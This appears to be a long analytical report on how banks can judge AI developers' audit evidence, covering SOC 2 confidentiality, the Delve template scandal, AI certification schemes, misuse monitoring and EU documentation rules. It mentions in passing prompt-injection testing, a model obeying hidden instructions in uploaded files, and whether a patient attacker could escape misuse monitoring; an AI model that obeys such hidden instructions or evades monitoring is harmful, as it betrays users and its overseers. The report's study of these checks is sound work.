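A regulator's formal demand, backed by law, plainly counts as "compelled" disclosure. An informal request may not, so if an examiner casually asks to see the supplier file, the bank should ask for a request that relies on the examiner's legal powers. The bank may also have to keep the examination confidential, in which case the duty to warn OpenAI no longer applies.

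The bank's clients may want to know what happens to their credit files. The bank can point them to OpenAI's public pages and can probably tell them that it reviewed the audit evidence and decided to use the service. It can't describe the exceptions in the report, even in its own words, because the terms cover the information as well as the document. A client considering OpenAI's service for itself can ask OpenAI for a copy of the report. Salesforce's page shows how a supplier can solve this for all its clients at once, by making each of them accept the developer's terms.

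The terms give journalists no way to obtain the audit evidence unless OpenAI agrees. Whistleblower laws may override a contract in some cases, especially when someone reports wrongdoing to the authorities, but an employee who thinks a control test was sloppy would be unwise to rely on them.

### What secrecy is supposed to buy

Sensiba's main argument for restricting SOC 2 reports is that they describe the audited company's system in detail and list its controls, which competitors or attackers could use. This is a sound reason to withhold those parts of a report, but a weaker reason to withhold parts that would not help an attacker, such as the auditor's name, the dates, the number of exceptions and the sample sizes.

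Confidentiality may also make reports more candid. A developer that knows its competitors will read every exception has a motive to choose easy controls, narrow the scope or argue with the auditor over each finding. If only customers under contract will see the exceptions, the developer can tolerate a few embarrassing ones. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders can't compare the confidential reports with what the same companies would have published.

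Confidentiality terms keep customers from easily comparing reports. A large bank with reports from hundreds of suppliers can compare them to see whether one auditor writes much the same thing about every client, but a small bank with five AI suppliers can't learn much that way. In principle, small banks could pool their reports through a consortium of the kind the American banking agencies proposed in 2026. Under terms like OpenAI's, however, the consortium is a third party, so the banks would need every supplier's consent.

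The terms also prevent a customer who notices something wrong from warning anyone. If the bank found that two suppliers' reports had the same typing error in the same test result, it could stop buying from both, but it couldn't show the pages to another bank. Read literally, the terms even stop it from attaching the report to a complaint to the state board that licenses the auditor, because no law requires the complaint.

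### The Delve case

In March 2026, critics of the compliance company Delve published a comparison of hundreds of leaked confidential audit reports. Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies collect evidence for SOC 2 and other audits. It raised $32 million in 2025, and its clients included AI start-ups such as Lovable.

In late December 2025, a few hundred Delve clients received an anonymous email claiming that the company had left a spreadsheet of their audit reports open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive replied to clients that the fraud claims were false, but confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports. *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, by the accounting firm Boulay, dates the public accusation to March 18, 2026. In *Delve*, the pseudonymous DeepDelver (2026) described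 working at a client company that had received the December email and investigating with users at other clients.

The group set aside 81 of its 575 text files that concerned ISO 27001 and counted the remaining 494 as SOC 2 reports. It searched these reports for particular sentences and found one about security software on laptops in 493 of them. A garbled description of "cloud architecture" also appeared in 493, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492.

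Later accounts turned this into a stronger claim. Chio (2026), for instance, wrote in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the investigation found 493 of the reports to be nearly identical. The search for a few sentences found them in almost all the files, which makes a shared template likely but doesn't measure how similar the rest of the text is. DeepDelver claims that everything came from the template except four items supplied by the client (a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart), but the counts alone don't prove that.

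A shared template would not be very damaging. Many small software companies rent the same cloud servers and adopt the same controls, so it would be odd if each described them in different words.

The test results are harder to explain. Of the 494 files, 259 were Type 2 reports, which include test results. DeepDelver found that all 259 had the same conclusions, including for four controls that the auditor supposedly could not test because the relevant event had never happened. According to the reports, none of the 259 companies had suffered a security incident, made a significant change in key staff or lost a customer during the period. For the control on cyberattack insurance, every report gave a conclusion about incidents, which has little to do with whether the company had bought insurance. The conclusion about security incidents was missing the same word in every report ("because there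 no security incidents"). DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the test results and the auditor's opinion before the client had filled in its own description.

### Delve's answer

In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies producing fake reports or evidence. It says it is a software platform that gives auditors access to evidence and a draft report, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Clients can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve attributes the overlap in wording to standard sets of controls and to templates that the auditors supply. It describes its ready-made board minutes as starting points for clients to edit. In a later post, Delve accuses its critics of using fabricated claims and out-of-context screenshots.

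Part of this answer is convincing. The leaked files were drafts, and an auditor could have replaced every placeholder in the final version. Standard controls would also explain the sentence about laptop security, but they don't explain finished test results in reports for clients that had not yet described their systems. Delve says the draft comes before the auditor's tests, so any results in the drafts were either placeholders or fabrications. Only the final reports and the auditors' working papers could show which.

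DeepDelver alleges that two audit firms handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months and signed what Delve had written. An auditor who did that would have broken the profession's most basic rule, that auditors design their own tests and reach their own conclusions. The soundness of the final reports depends on whether the auditors did this work, not on who wrote the drafts or how carefully.

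The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Delve's founders called the accusations "a targeted cyberattack" and a smear campaign in a video on April 3. This seems inconsistent with the chief executive's earlier explanation of human error, unless the two statements were about different material. Y Combinator has removed Delve from its programme, which one founder described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including Lovable announced moves to rival platforms. Delve has offered clients a free second audit, a free penetration test and formal letters from their auditors to show to customers. The offer does not amount to an admission that the first audits were unsound, because some clients would have accepted it either way.

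None of this settles whether the auditors did their work. Chio, who runs a company that sells supplier-checking software, wrote on May 21, 2026, that the allegations remained unproven. The AICPA published a notice about allegations against a vendor of SOC services, which Pearlman describes in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*. According to Pearlman, the AICPA promised in the notice to act against members if it finds that auditors were unlicensed, had not enrolled in peer review or had not followed professional standards.

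### Would openness have exposed it sooner?

The case supports the argument that secrecy prevents useful comparisons, but less strongly than it first appears. Without the leak, a reader of one report could not have known that 258 others were missing the same word. But a careful reader could have noticed that the result for the insurance control made no sense, and could have asked the auditor about it without showing the report to anyone new.

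DeepDelver writes that quite a few large companies ticked a box and moved on without opening the report. Others asked for the penetration test report or the latest risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company, which by its own account had neither a real test nor a real assessment, lost several sales as a result. These customers worked out that something was missing even though they were under the same confidentiality terms as everyone else. Publishing the reports would not have helped the companies that ignored them, but it might have allowed a single outsider to spot the problem and warn everyone.

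The leak also did some of the damage that confidentiality is meant to prevent. DeepDelver describes the drafts as containing signatures, private information about individuals and confidential diagrams of clients' systems. The post links to the files, which exposed the network diagrams of companies that had done nothing wrong. Two days after the accusation, Scape, one of Delve's clients, insisted in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and operated independently of Delve. That may well be true, but Scape's customers can no longer take a report prepared through Delve as proof.

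One compromise would be to publish the opinion, the auditor's name and the results column of the control table, while keeping the system description and diagrams confidential. Anyone could then have seen that 259 of these columns were identical. Some results would need redaction because they reveal unrepaired weaknesses that an attacker could use, but "no customer terminations during the period" would not.

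### Checks on auditors that need no publicity

Someone with confidential access to the reports can compare them without a leak. American accountants already have a system of this kind, called peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect a sample of its work. According to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), firms in its programme must have a review every three years. States can make peer review compulsory. The New York State Education Department (2026) notes that its programme at first covered only firms with three or more certified public accountants, until a 2017 change in the law extended it to every firm that provides audits and similar services.

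Reviewers knew about the risk well before the Delve case. A December 2022 peer reviewer alert (discussed by the Minnesota accountants' society, MNCPA, 2024) warned that auditors might rely too heavily on information from SOC 2 software without testing whether the software worked properly. The problem evidently persisted, since the AICPA has had to give reviewers more detailed instructions.

Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes how peer reviewers should check firms that perform SOC 2 audits. Reviewers should ask how a firm uses outside software and whether its timetables are realistic, and they should recognise that looking at one SOC 2 audit is often not enough. If they see signs of trouble, they may pick several audits, often about five, led by different partners, and compare the reports with one another and with those of earlier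 years. If a firm fails to tailor its work and its reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients, the AICPA treats the audits as "nonconforming", meaning that they fall short of professional standards in important respects. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let outsiders review its finished work.

Five reports would have been enough to reveal the pattern that DeepDelver describes. If 493 of 494 files share a sentence, at least four of any five will contain it. This assumes that the final reports kept the wording of the drafts and that the five came from firms that used those drafts, but a reviewer with the final reports could check both assumptions. The reviewer would also have the auditor's working papers, which a leak of reports would not include.

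Pearlman, a researcher at a company that sells supplier risk software, explains that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A firm that enrolled in January 2025 could sign hundreds of reports before its first review in July 2026, while truthfully telling customers that it was enrolled. Pearlman adds that the people behind a bad firm could start another one and get a new grace period. Most new firms are presumably honest, and a reviewer can't inspect work that a firm hasn't done yet, but a first review after six months would leave much less time for abuse.

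Discipline may be an even weaker point. *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026), by the compliance company Probo, claims that people have repeatedly reported audit firms for meaningless work and that no firm has faced meaningful discipline. Probo competes in the market it criticizes and gains when its rivals are embarrassed. Still, customers mostly cannot see complaints or their outcomes, so a bank has no good way to check whether Probo is right.

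Customers can check whether an audit firm is licensed. The website SOC 2 Auditors explains that a state licence, AICPA membership and enrolment in peer review are separate. Only the licence gives a firm the legal authority to issue a SOC 2 report, and a state board can suspend the licence. The result of a completed peer review is better evidence than a licence that the firm does the work properly.

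Customers can check ISO certificates in the registers that certifiers and accreditation bodies keep. A register lets the bank confirm that a certificate is genuine and that the certifier has not withdrawn it. This would catch a forged certificate but not a real one from a certifier that never visited the developer, so accreditation still matters.

The bank can also question the auditor directly. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, recommends finding out whether an auditor has a business relationship with the compliance software vendor and how many clients it audits each year. A small firm that signs several hundred reports a year needs to explain how it has time to do the audits. *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary from Mondaq, advises being curious when dozens of companies all report zero incidents.

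All of these checks depend on knowing who the auditor is. OpenAI's public security page refers to "an independent third-party auditor" without naming the firm. A customer who has opened the SOC 2 report can find the name there and look up the firm's licence and peer review, but the public can't. Under terms like those on Salesforce's page, a customer who learned the name only from the report may not pass it on. OpenAI could easily publish the name, and doing so would not help an attacker.

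## Evidence about the safety of the AI itself

A SOC 2 audit does not measure how often an AI service leaves a past default out of a credit summary. The bank's security team is also unlikely to find this in the documents with "AI" in the title that developers and certifiers offer, because most of them cover how an organisation manages AI or the security of the system around a model. When outsiders do test the AI, they often test a finished product, such as a customer service agent, rather than the model underneath it.

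### ISO/IEC 42001 has no pass mark for models

To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, an organisation has to write an AI policy, make particular people responsible, assess the risks of its AI systems, consider their possible effects on individuals and society, and correct its methods when something goes wrong. It also records which of the 38 controls in an annex it applies and why, much as it would for ISO/IEC 27001. According to the certification body DQS, the audit follows the same pattern too.

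Suppose a developer's rules require it to test every new model for omissions in summaries, and a senior manager to approve the release if the model omits more than 2% of important facts. The certifier's auditor picks a recent release and asks for the test record. The model omitted 3%, and the manager approved the release with a written explanation. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the process worked. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so the auditor has no basis to object to the 3%, and a developer with a laxer rule could hold the same certificate.

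Organisations that offer rival or additional schemes acknowledge this limit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, ISO/IEC 42001 demonstrates that the management system exists. HITRUST, an American security certifier, makes the related point in *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition* that governance "does not prove that an AI system is secure". Both organisations want companies to add their schemes to the ISO certificate, so they have a motive to stress what it lacks, but their description of it is accurate.

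The certificate is still useful to the bank. A developer that has to keep test records for an auditor is less likely to forget the tests, and the bank can ask to see what the process produced. The certificate's value also depends on the quality of the certifier's work. A companion standard, summarised in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), sets requirements for the competence and consistency of bodies that certify AI management systems.

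### Anthropic's certificate and others like it

Anthropic announced its certificate on January 13, 2025, and called itself one of the first frontier AI labs to obtain one. In the announcement, it says the certificate covers "our AI management system" and names no model or product. The bank's team can check the exact scope in the certificate, which is on Anthropic's trust portal.

In the same announcement, Anthropic lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the main elements of the framework that the certificate validates. The standard required the certifier, Schellman, to confirm that Anthropic had a suitable process and followed it, but not to repeat the tests or decide whether Claude was safe enough to release. A reader could easily misread the announcement to mean that Schellman found the tests rigorous or the results good.

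The certificate is also older than the models customers might rely on it for. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, did not exist in January 2025. This matters less than it would for a test report, because a management system is supposed to govern future models too and the certifier returns to check on it. But a bank that buys access to Fable 5.1 can't treat the certificate as a judgement on that model.

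OpenAI and Oracle hold certificates for the same standard, and Oracle got its certificate from Schellman as well. In October 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) reported that Anthropic had posted its certificate in the alliance's public registry, alongside Sierra and Zendesk, which sell customer service software. A company that trains some of the world's most capable models can therefore hold the same certificate as one that adds AI to a help desk, because each has shown that it manages its own AI risks, even though those risks are very different.

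Oracle writes that customers who use its certified AI services "inherit key elements" of its management system, such as its methods for assessing risk. This might save a bank some paperwork, but the bank would still have to assess what happens when one of its loan officers trusts a faulty AI summary, since Oracle has no way of knowing how the bank makes lending decisions.

### HITRUST checks the security of AI systems

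HITRUST's AI certification covers the technology more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It applies to AI systems in use and has up to 44 requirements, depending on the kind of AI and the data involved. HITRUST chose them to counter 13 threats, including prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), poisoned training data, model theft and "excessive agency" (an AI having more power to act than its task needs).

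The AI provider scores itself on each requirement from 0 to 100, in steps of 25. An outside assessor then checks the scores by interviewing staff, inspecting logs and settings, observing operations and sometimes repeating a control. HITRUST reviews a sample of the assessor's work. According to HITRUST, the one-year certificate requires an average score of at least 83. The two-year certificate requires an average of 62, but the provider must also pass HITRUST's general two-year security assessment and have a partial check after one year.

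An average score can hide serious gaps. A system that uses generative AI is scored on at least 41 requirements. If it scored 100 on 35 of them and zero on the other six, its average would be just over 85 and it would pass. A seventh zero would lower the average to just below 83. Real results are unlikely to be this uneven, but a customer who knows only that a provider is certified can't rule out a serious gap in, for example, output filtering. The full report has appendices for gaps and planned corrections, which the bank should read first.

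The assessor also does not have to attack the model. For the requirement on security evaluations such as red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, the assessor looks for evidence that the provider carries them out. In its sample report about a fictional company, HITRUST (2025) states that the assessment leaves out fairness, the use of personal data for training, and AI safety, which it defines as "ensuring the AI system does not harm individuals". Our bank could therefore get good evidence that outsiders would struggle to tamper with the summariser, but none about whether its summaries are right.

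HITRUST also refuses to certify software that someone has built but not installed. A developer could seek a certificate for the platform on which it serves its models to customers, but not for designing and testing them. A bank could apply if it builds its own summariser on a developer's API, but not if its loan officers only paste files into another company's chatbot, because it would then have no AI system of its own to assess.

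A bank that did apply could reuse part of the developer's results. HITRUST lets companies "inherit" 25 of the 44 requirements, fully or partly, from the model's provider. For example, the bank would not have to prove who can access a model that runs on the developer's servers. This only works if the developer has gone through an assessment itself and agreed to share the results.

Until recently, a provider could get the AI certificate only together with one of HITRUST's general security certificates. HITRUST reasoned, rightly, that nobody can give meaningful assurance about an AI's security without looking at the cloud services and data centres it runs on. HITRUST now also sells the AI certificate on its own, so a customer should ask how much of that infrastructure a stand-alone assessment covered.

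The results are confidential unless the provider decides otherwise. For assessments whose draft reports appeared after September 10, 2026, HITRUST requires providers to share reports through its website. Each assessment has a summary page there, which is private by default. Even if the provider makes that page public, it must approve each recipient before they can download a report, and it can share either the full report or a short confirmation of the outcome. Every downloaded copy carries the recipient's organisation, email address and download date, and recipients may not share it outside their organisation. If someone leaked a batch of these reports, as happened with Delve, the markings could help identify whose copies they were.

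### AIUC-1 tests agents

AI agents take actions as well as write text. *AIUC-1 Certification*, from Fin, which sells customer service agents, gives examples such as opening customers' records, starting workflows and calling other software. A mistake in one of these actions can do damage before anyone reads what the agent wrote.

In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance, launched AIUC-1, a certification scheme for such agents. The scheme has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. It is the only scheme here in which someone other than the seller tests how the AI behaves. According to Schellman, the first firm that AIUC approved as an auditor, AIUC runs attack scenarios against the system in production to check for invented facts, prompt injection, data leaks,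 unsafe use of tools and harmful output. Schellman then examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

A full audit takes place once a year, with new technical tests every quarter. This suits AI better than an annual audit alone. If a vendor replaces the model inside its agent in April and the next test is in June, customers rely on results for the old model for two months instead of most of a year. However, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

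More worryingly, Zeltser observes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which of its agents to submit. The bank should find out which agent, tools, model version and data flows the audit covered. Some safety and society controls also concern matters of judgement, and a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone. A customer worried about harmful advice should therefore ask what tests, if any, the agent went through under the "safety" heading.

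AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, approves the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It also helps companies find and fix their gaps before the tests, in a process that the Cloud Security Alliance says typically takes four to eight weeks. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and contributed to the 2008 financial crisis by inflating ratings. AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss.

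The founders' argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears and whether the insured losses are the ones customers worry about. If an agent gives thousands of people slightly bad advice and nobody files a claim, the insurer loses nothing. Schellman describes its work as free of conflicts of interest. That may be true of the audit, but Schellman's independence doesn't cover the technical tests, which AIUC carries out.

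The public mostly sees badges and headline figures. Companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry can display an AIUC-1 mark on their public listings. ElevenLabs, which sells voice AI, advertises that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests across 14 categories of risk. This figure does not show how many tests the agents passed. A company could advertise the same figure whether its agent resisted all 5,835 attacks or failed 300 of them before engineers made repairs. To distinguish these cases, a customer would need the results for each category, the test conditions and the standard for passing.

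### STAR for AI begins with a questionnaire

The Cloud Security Alliance's own scheme, STAR for AI, has the advantage of a public registry. It is based on the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security and governance measures. The June 2026 version of the matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

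Level 1 is a self-assessment, like OpenAI's STAR entry, except that the published questionnaire covers these AI controls. The provider can submit the answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated tool that grades them and awards a badge if they are good enough. When the tool is used with the Alliance's general cloud questionnaire, the provider privately receives detailed scores and suggestions for improvement, according to SecurityBrief UK. Providers that are not members of the Alliance can revise and resubmit up to ten times.

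The tool grades what the provider has written, so while it is sensible to let a provider correct a vague answer, ten rounds of feedback could improve the answers without improving the controls. A customer who reads the public questionnaire at least knows what the provider has claimed, and can quote it back if that turns out to be false.

Level 2 is supposed to add independent assurance. In its first version, from November 2025, a provider needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a score from the automated tool. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allowed providers to answer "yes" for controls with minor gaps if they documented the gaps and set dates for closing them. An accredited certifier examined the management system, but the automated tool scored the answers about particular controls. The Alliance has since added routes to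 Level 2 that build on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. The bank should therefore check which route a provider took before giving a Level 2 badge much weight.

Like the other schemes, STAR for AI leaves some checking to the customer. The Cloud Security Alliance advises organisations that use AI to get the provider's audit report or certificate, look for gaps that matter to their own use, and raise them with the provider. For the loan officers' summariser, the first gap to raise would be accuracy on credit files.

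### Test results and conversations about safeguards

In its Transparency Hub of August 2025, Anthropic (2025) puts the results of safety evaluations and red teaming in its system cards, which anyone can read, and offers compliance documents on its cybersecurity through the trust portal. It also names outside organisations that have tested its models, including the British and American government institutes and METR, a non-profit evaluator. If the bank wants to know how Claude behaves, it would normally do better to start with the system card than with a request for the SOC 2 report.

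A developer could still show a large customer unpublished results, perhaps during a sales meeting or an early trial of a new model. If the customer had accepted terms like OpenAI's, outsiders would probably never hear of it, so it is hard to judge from public documents how common this is. A bank shown such results should ask who ran the tests, on which version of the model, and whether it may keep the report. If the developer ran the tests itself, the results are not third-party audit evidence.

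A developer and its customers can cooperate closely without involving test results. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a way of monitoring its most capable models for misuse without storing customers' records on its own systems. Eight members of an American financial industry group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo spent months helping work out the requirements. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, more than 100 customers contributed to the design, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

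The banks wanted to know who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what the automated review could access, and when a person might look at the data. Under the new arrangement, a bank can keep the activity records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search the records for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberweapons. They send any alerts to the bank, and no one at Anthropic reads them.

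In this negotiation about safeguards, the banks gained control but did not receive an outside assessment of how well the detection works. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how long a period of activity the systems analyse at a time, which an expert would need to know to estimate whether a patient attacker could escape notice. The alerts will give each bank useful evidence about activity on its own accounts, but not about how the model behaves elsewhere.

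The episode also qualifies the banking trade groups' complaint that banks cannot bargain with AI developers. The largest American banks, acting together and alongside other big companies, obtained different terms. A small bank may benefit from those terms if it buys the same service, but it would probably have struggled to start the talks.

A customer of any size can produce its own evidence about the accuracy of credit summaries. In a few days of staff time, the bank could have the service summarise 500 old credit files with known defaults and count the omissions. Unlike the certificates in this section, the result would apply to the bank's own files and the version of the service that its loan officers use.

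### What EU law gives to companies that build on a model

In the European Union, some customers have a legal right to information about a model. Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation should give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The obligation took effect on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

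A customer's right to the documentation under Article 53(1)(b) depends on what it does with the model. A German bank that builds its own credit summariser on a developer's model, and puts it into service under its own name, can ask for the documentation. If the same bank only gives its staff a ready-made chatbot, it is a user of someone else's system and has no right to the documentation under that article.

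Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum content. The provider must describe the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be part of, its acceptable use rules, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs. The provider must also explain the technical means needed to build on the model and describe the data used for training, testing and validation, including where the data came from and how the provider selected it.

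This list does not include test results. Article 53(1)(a) requires the provider to record its testing process and evaluation results in a separate, fuller set of documents, which it must give to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. A provider could argue that lawmakers therefore meant evaluation results for regulators and a general account of limitations for customers. The German bank could reply that it can't have a "good understanding" of a model's limitations without knowing how often the model fails. The bank has the better argument where a known weakness affects its intended use, but it would be hard to read the text as giving it a right to every red-team report.

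The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, which lists the items these duties require and marks whether each is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Providers that sign up to this part of the Code also agree to answer those companies' requests for further information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. This commitment may be more useful to the German bank than the form, because the bank can ask specifically about summaries of credit files.

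The duty to inform customers is subject to protections for intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. A provider would have a fair case for withholding how it puts together its training data or its exact method of detecting misuse. The case for withholding the number of parameters is less clear, because many developers treat it as a secret but Annex XII lists it, and the Act leaves room for dispute about how much a provider may withhold from an item it expressly requires. A bank that receives a form with blanks should at least ask the provider to mark which ones are trade secrets, so that it can tell a refusal from an oversight.

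The provider writes this documentation itself, as it would a bridge letter, and no outsider has to check it before the customer relies on it, so it is not an audit. It does carry more legal weight than a sales brochure, because the European Commission can demand information from a provider and fine it for breaking these rules. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

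### Which document for which question

| Question | Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have a process for managing AI risks? | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
| Has an outsider checked the AI system's defences against attack? | HITRUST AI Security report | Recipients the provider approves |
| How did a particular agent behave under attack? | AIUC-1 audit report and quarterly test results | Customers, if the vendor shares them; the public sees the badge |
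| Which AI controls does the provider claim to have? | STAR for AI questionnaire | Anyone |
| How did the model perform in the developer's safety tests? | System card | Anyone |
| What do companies need to know to build on the model? | Annex XII documentation | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems and fall under the EU's AI Act |
| How often does the service omit a default from this bank's files? | The bank's own test | The bank |

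## Whether confidential evidence can replace a public system card

A developer could stop publishing system cards and refer its business customers to its trust portal, where they can read third-party reports and perhaps some unpublished test results. A bank's security team might not object if it already has an account on the portal and has never read a full system card.

No developer is known to have defended such a change in full, so the case for it below is a reconstruction. It needs four premises:

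- The documents in the portal answer the questions that a system card answers.
- The customers who can open the portal are the people who bear the risk.
- Customers can act on what they read there.
- Developers write more frankly for readers under contract than for the public.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks AI developers each year by how much they tell the public. One company declined an invitation to take part in the latest edition because it considered this type of transparency inappropriate for companies that focus on business customers, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The paper doesn't name the company or give its reasoning. The company may have thought that business customers can ask for whatever they need and that nobody else needs to know.

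### The questions each document answers

A system card and a SOC 2 report have very little in common, as a comparison of their subjects shows.

| Usual subject in a system card | Nearest part of a SOC 2 report |
|---|---|
| What the model can do | System description, which covers the service and not the model's abilities |
| Whether it refuses harmful requests | None |
| Whether it obeys hidden instructions in a file | None, or at most a control that requires such tests |
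| Whether it could help someone build a weapon | None |
| Whether it deceives its users | None |
| How the developer protects the model weights | Access controls, if the audited system includes the machines that hold the weights |

The Index is a broader check, with 100 questions about each company. A SOC 2 report would help answer only a few of them, such as how long the developer keeps users' data and how it guards against the theft of model weights. The certificates in the portal add little information about how a particular model behaves.

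A defender of replacement could easily fix this by proposing that the developer write the same system card as before and put it in the portal, under the same terms as the SOC 2 report. Customers would then lose nothing, and the case would depend on the other three premises.

### People who never buy the service

Suppose a fraudster opens an account with the bank's AI developer and uses the model to write letters that imitate a pension fund. A retired teacher believes one of them and loses her savings. The developer may have tested how often its model agrees to write such letters, and the result matters more to her than to the bank. But if the system card is only in the customer portal, the bank can read the result while she can't, because she has never bought anything from the developer.

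She probably wouldn't have read a public card either, but journalists, academics, consumer groups and legislators read them and can look after her interests without asking the developer for an account.

A better defence is that customers will demand safe models for their own reasons and so protect everyone else. This works when their interests coincide with other people's. The bank wants a model that ignores hidden instructions in uploaded files, and so do the borrowers whose details are in those files. But the bank has little reason to demand protection against misuse by strangers, because it loses nothing when a fraudster uses the model to cheat people elsewhere. It might even prefer weaker safeguards, for example if its fraud department wants sample scam letters for staff training and the model refuses to write them.

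The bank's loan applicants are in a similar position to the teacher. If the model's output includes a default that never happened, the bank refuses the applicant a loan and loses at most a little business.

### What a customer can do with bad news

A big bank that finds a worrying result in confidential audit evidence can demand a repair, delay the contract or keep the model away from sensitive work. A journalist who finds the same result in a public system card has no contract to use as leverage. Big buyers can also change a developer's terms by acting together, as the American banks that helped design Anthropic's monitoring arrangement showed.

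But under terms like OpenAI's on Salesforce's page, the bank can't tell other customers what it has read without the developer's written consent. Suppose the bank reads in the portal that the model obeyed hidden instructions in 8% of tests with uploaded files, and persuades the developer to add a filter to the bank's account. A small credit union that uses the same model but never opened the document would still have no filter. The developer may well give everyone the filter, because different versions are a nuisance to maintain, but the credit union can't count on that.

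Public readers can also pressure developers in a way that customers can't. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late, and that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. The lawmakers could do so because anyone could see that the documents were missing. If Google had owed the documents only to customers, few outsiders would have known whether they existed.

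However, publication doesn't help outsiders much in checking results. Wan and colleagues found that only two of the 13 companies in the Index, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts needed to repeat the companies' own capability tests. Only IBM did so for its risk tests. Readers of the other companies' documents can compare figures and ask difficult questions, but they mostly have to trust that the figures are accurate.

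### Frankness and scrutiny

The premise about frankness has the most support. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish less about their models' risks than about their abilities. They suggest this is because good results help sell a model, while reports of risks could increase the developer's liability and bring lawsuits. A lawyer reviewing a draft system card has good reason to question a sentence admitting that the model gave usable instructions for a crime in three of 50 attempts.

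Developers give other reasons for withholding information. Google told the Index team that details of its training data could help someone poison it, and that figures on computing power, combined with other facts, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its approach. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic gave the same general reason, protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property.

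Still, developers would probably be less frank under confidentiality than this suggests. Wan and colleagues expect lawsuits from businesses as well as consumers, so a developer that fears liability has reason to be careful about what it tells customers too. A court can also order a company to hand over a confidential document. And some details, such as the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard, are too dangerous to send to thousands of customers under any contract. Customers would most likely gain facts that are embarrassing but harmless, such as failure rates, sample sizes and the number of tests the developer abandoned.

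Those facts are worth having, but replacing the public card would remove the readers most likely to notice a mistake. Anyone with an ordinary account can try a few of the requests that a public card describes and object if the model behaves differently. A customer who received the evidence in confidence could try them too, but couldn't publish the comparison. The Delve case suggests that documents can remain flawed for a long time when each reader sees only one of them.

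A developer can publish a system card and also give customers a confidential annex with the failure rates. Withdrawing the card would not tell those customers anything more. A developer might object that the two documents have to agree, so its lawyers' caution about the card would spread to the annex. Auditors already manage this problem when they issue a detailed SOC 2 report for restricted use and a SOC 3 summary for the public.

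Some fears about publication also look exaggerated. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index disclose how they protect their flagship model's weights from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, although both cite security when they decline to answer other questions. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosing this much does little or no harm to security.

### How the Transparency Index works

The Index is the best available measure of what developers tell the public. Of its 100 questions, each worth one point, 34 are about what goes into a model (such as training data and computing power), 30 are about the model itself (including its risks and safeguards), and 36 are about its use after release.

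The team contacted 23 companies in spring 2025. Seven wrote their own reports, which could include facts they had not disclosed before. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources and used an AI agent to search for material they had missed. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could respond before the scores became final, and their responses raised the average by almost ten points.

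| Company | Main buyers | Score out of 100 | Share of points for risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | 95 | 100% |
| Writer | Businesses | 72 | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | 66 | 60% |
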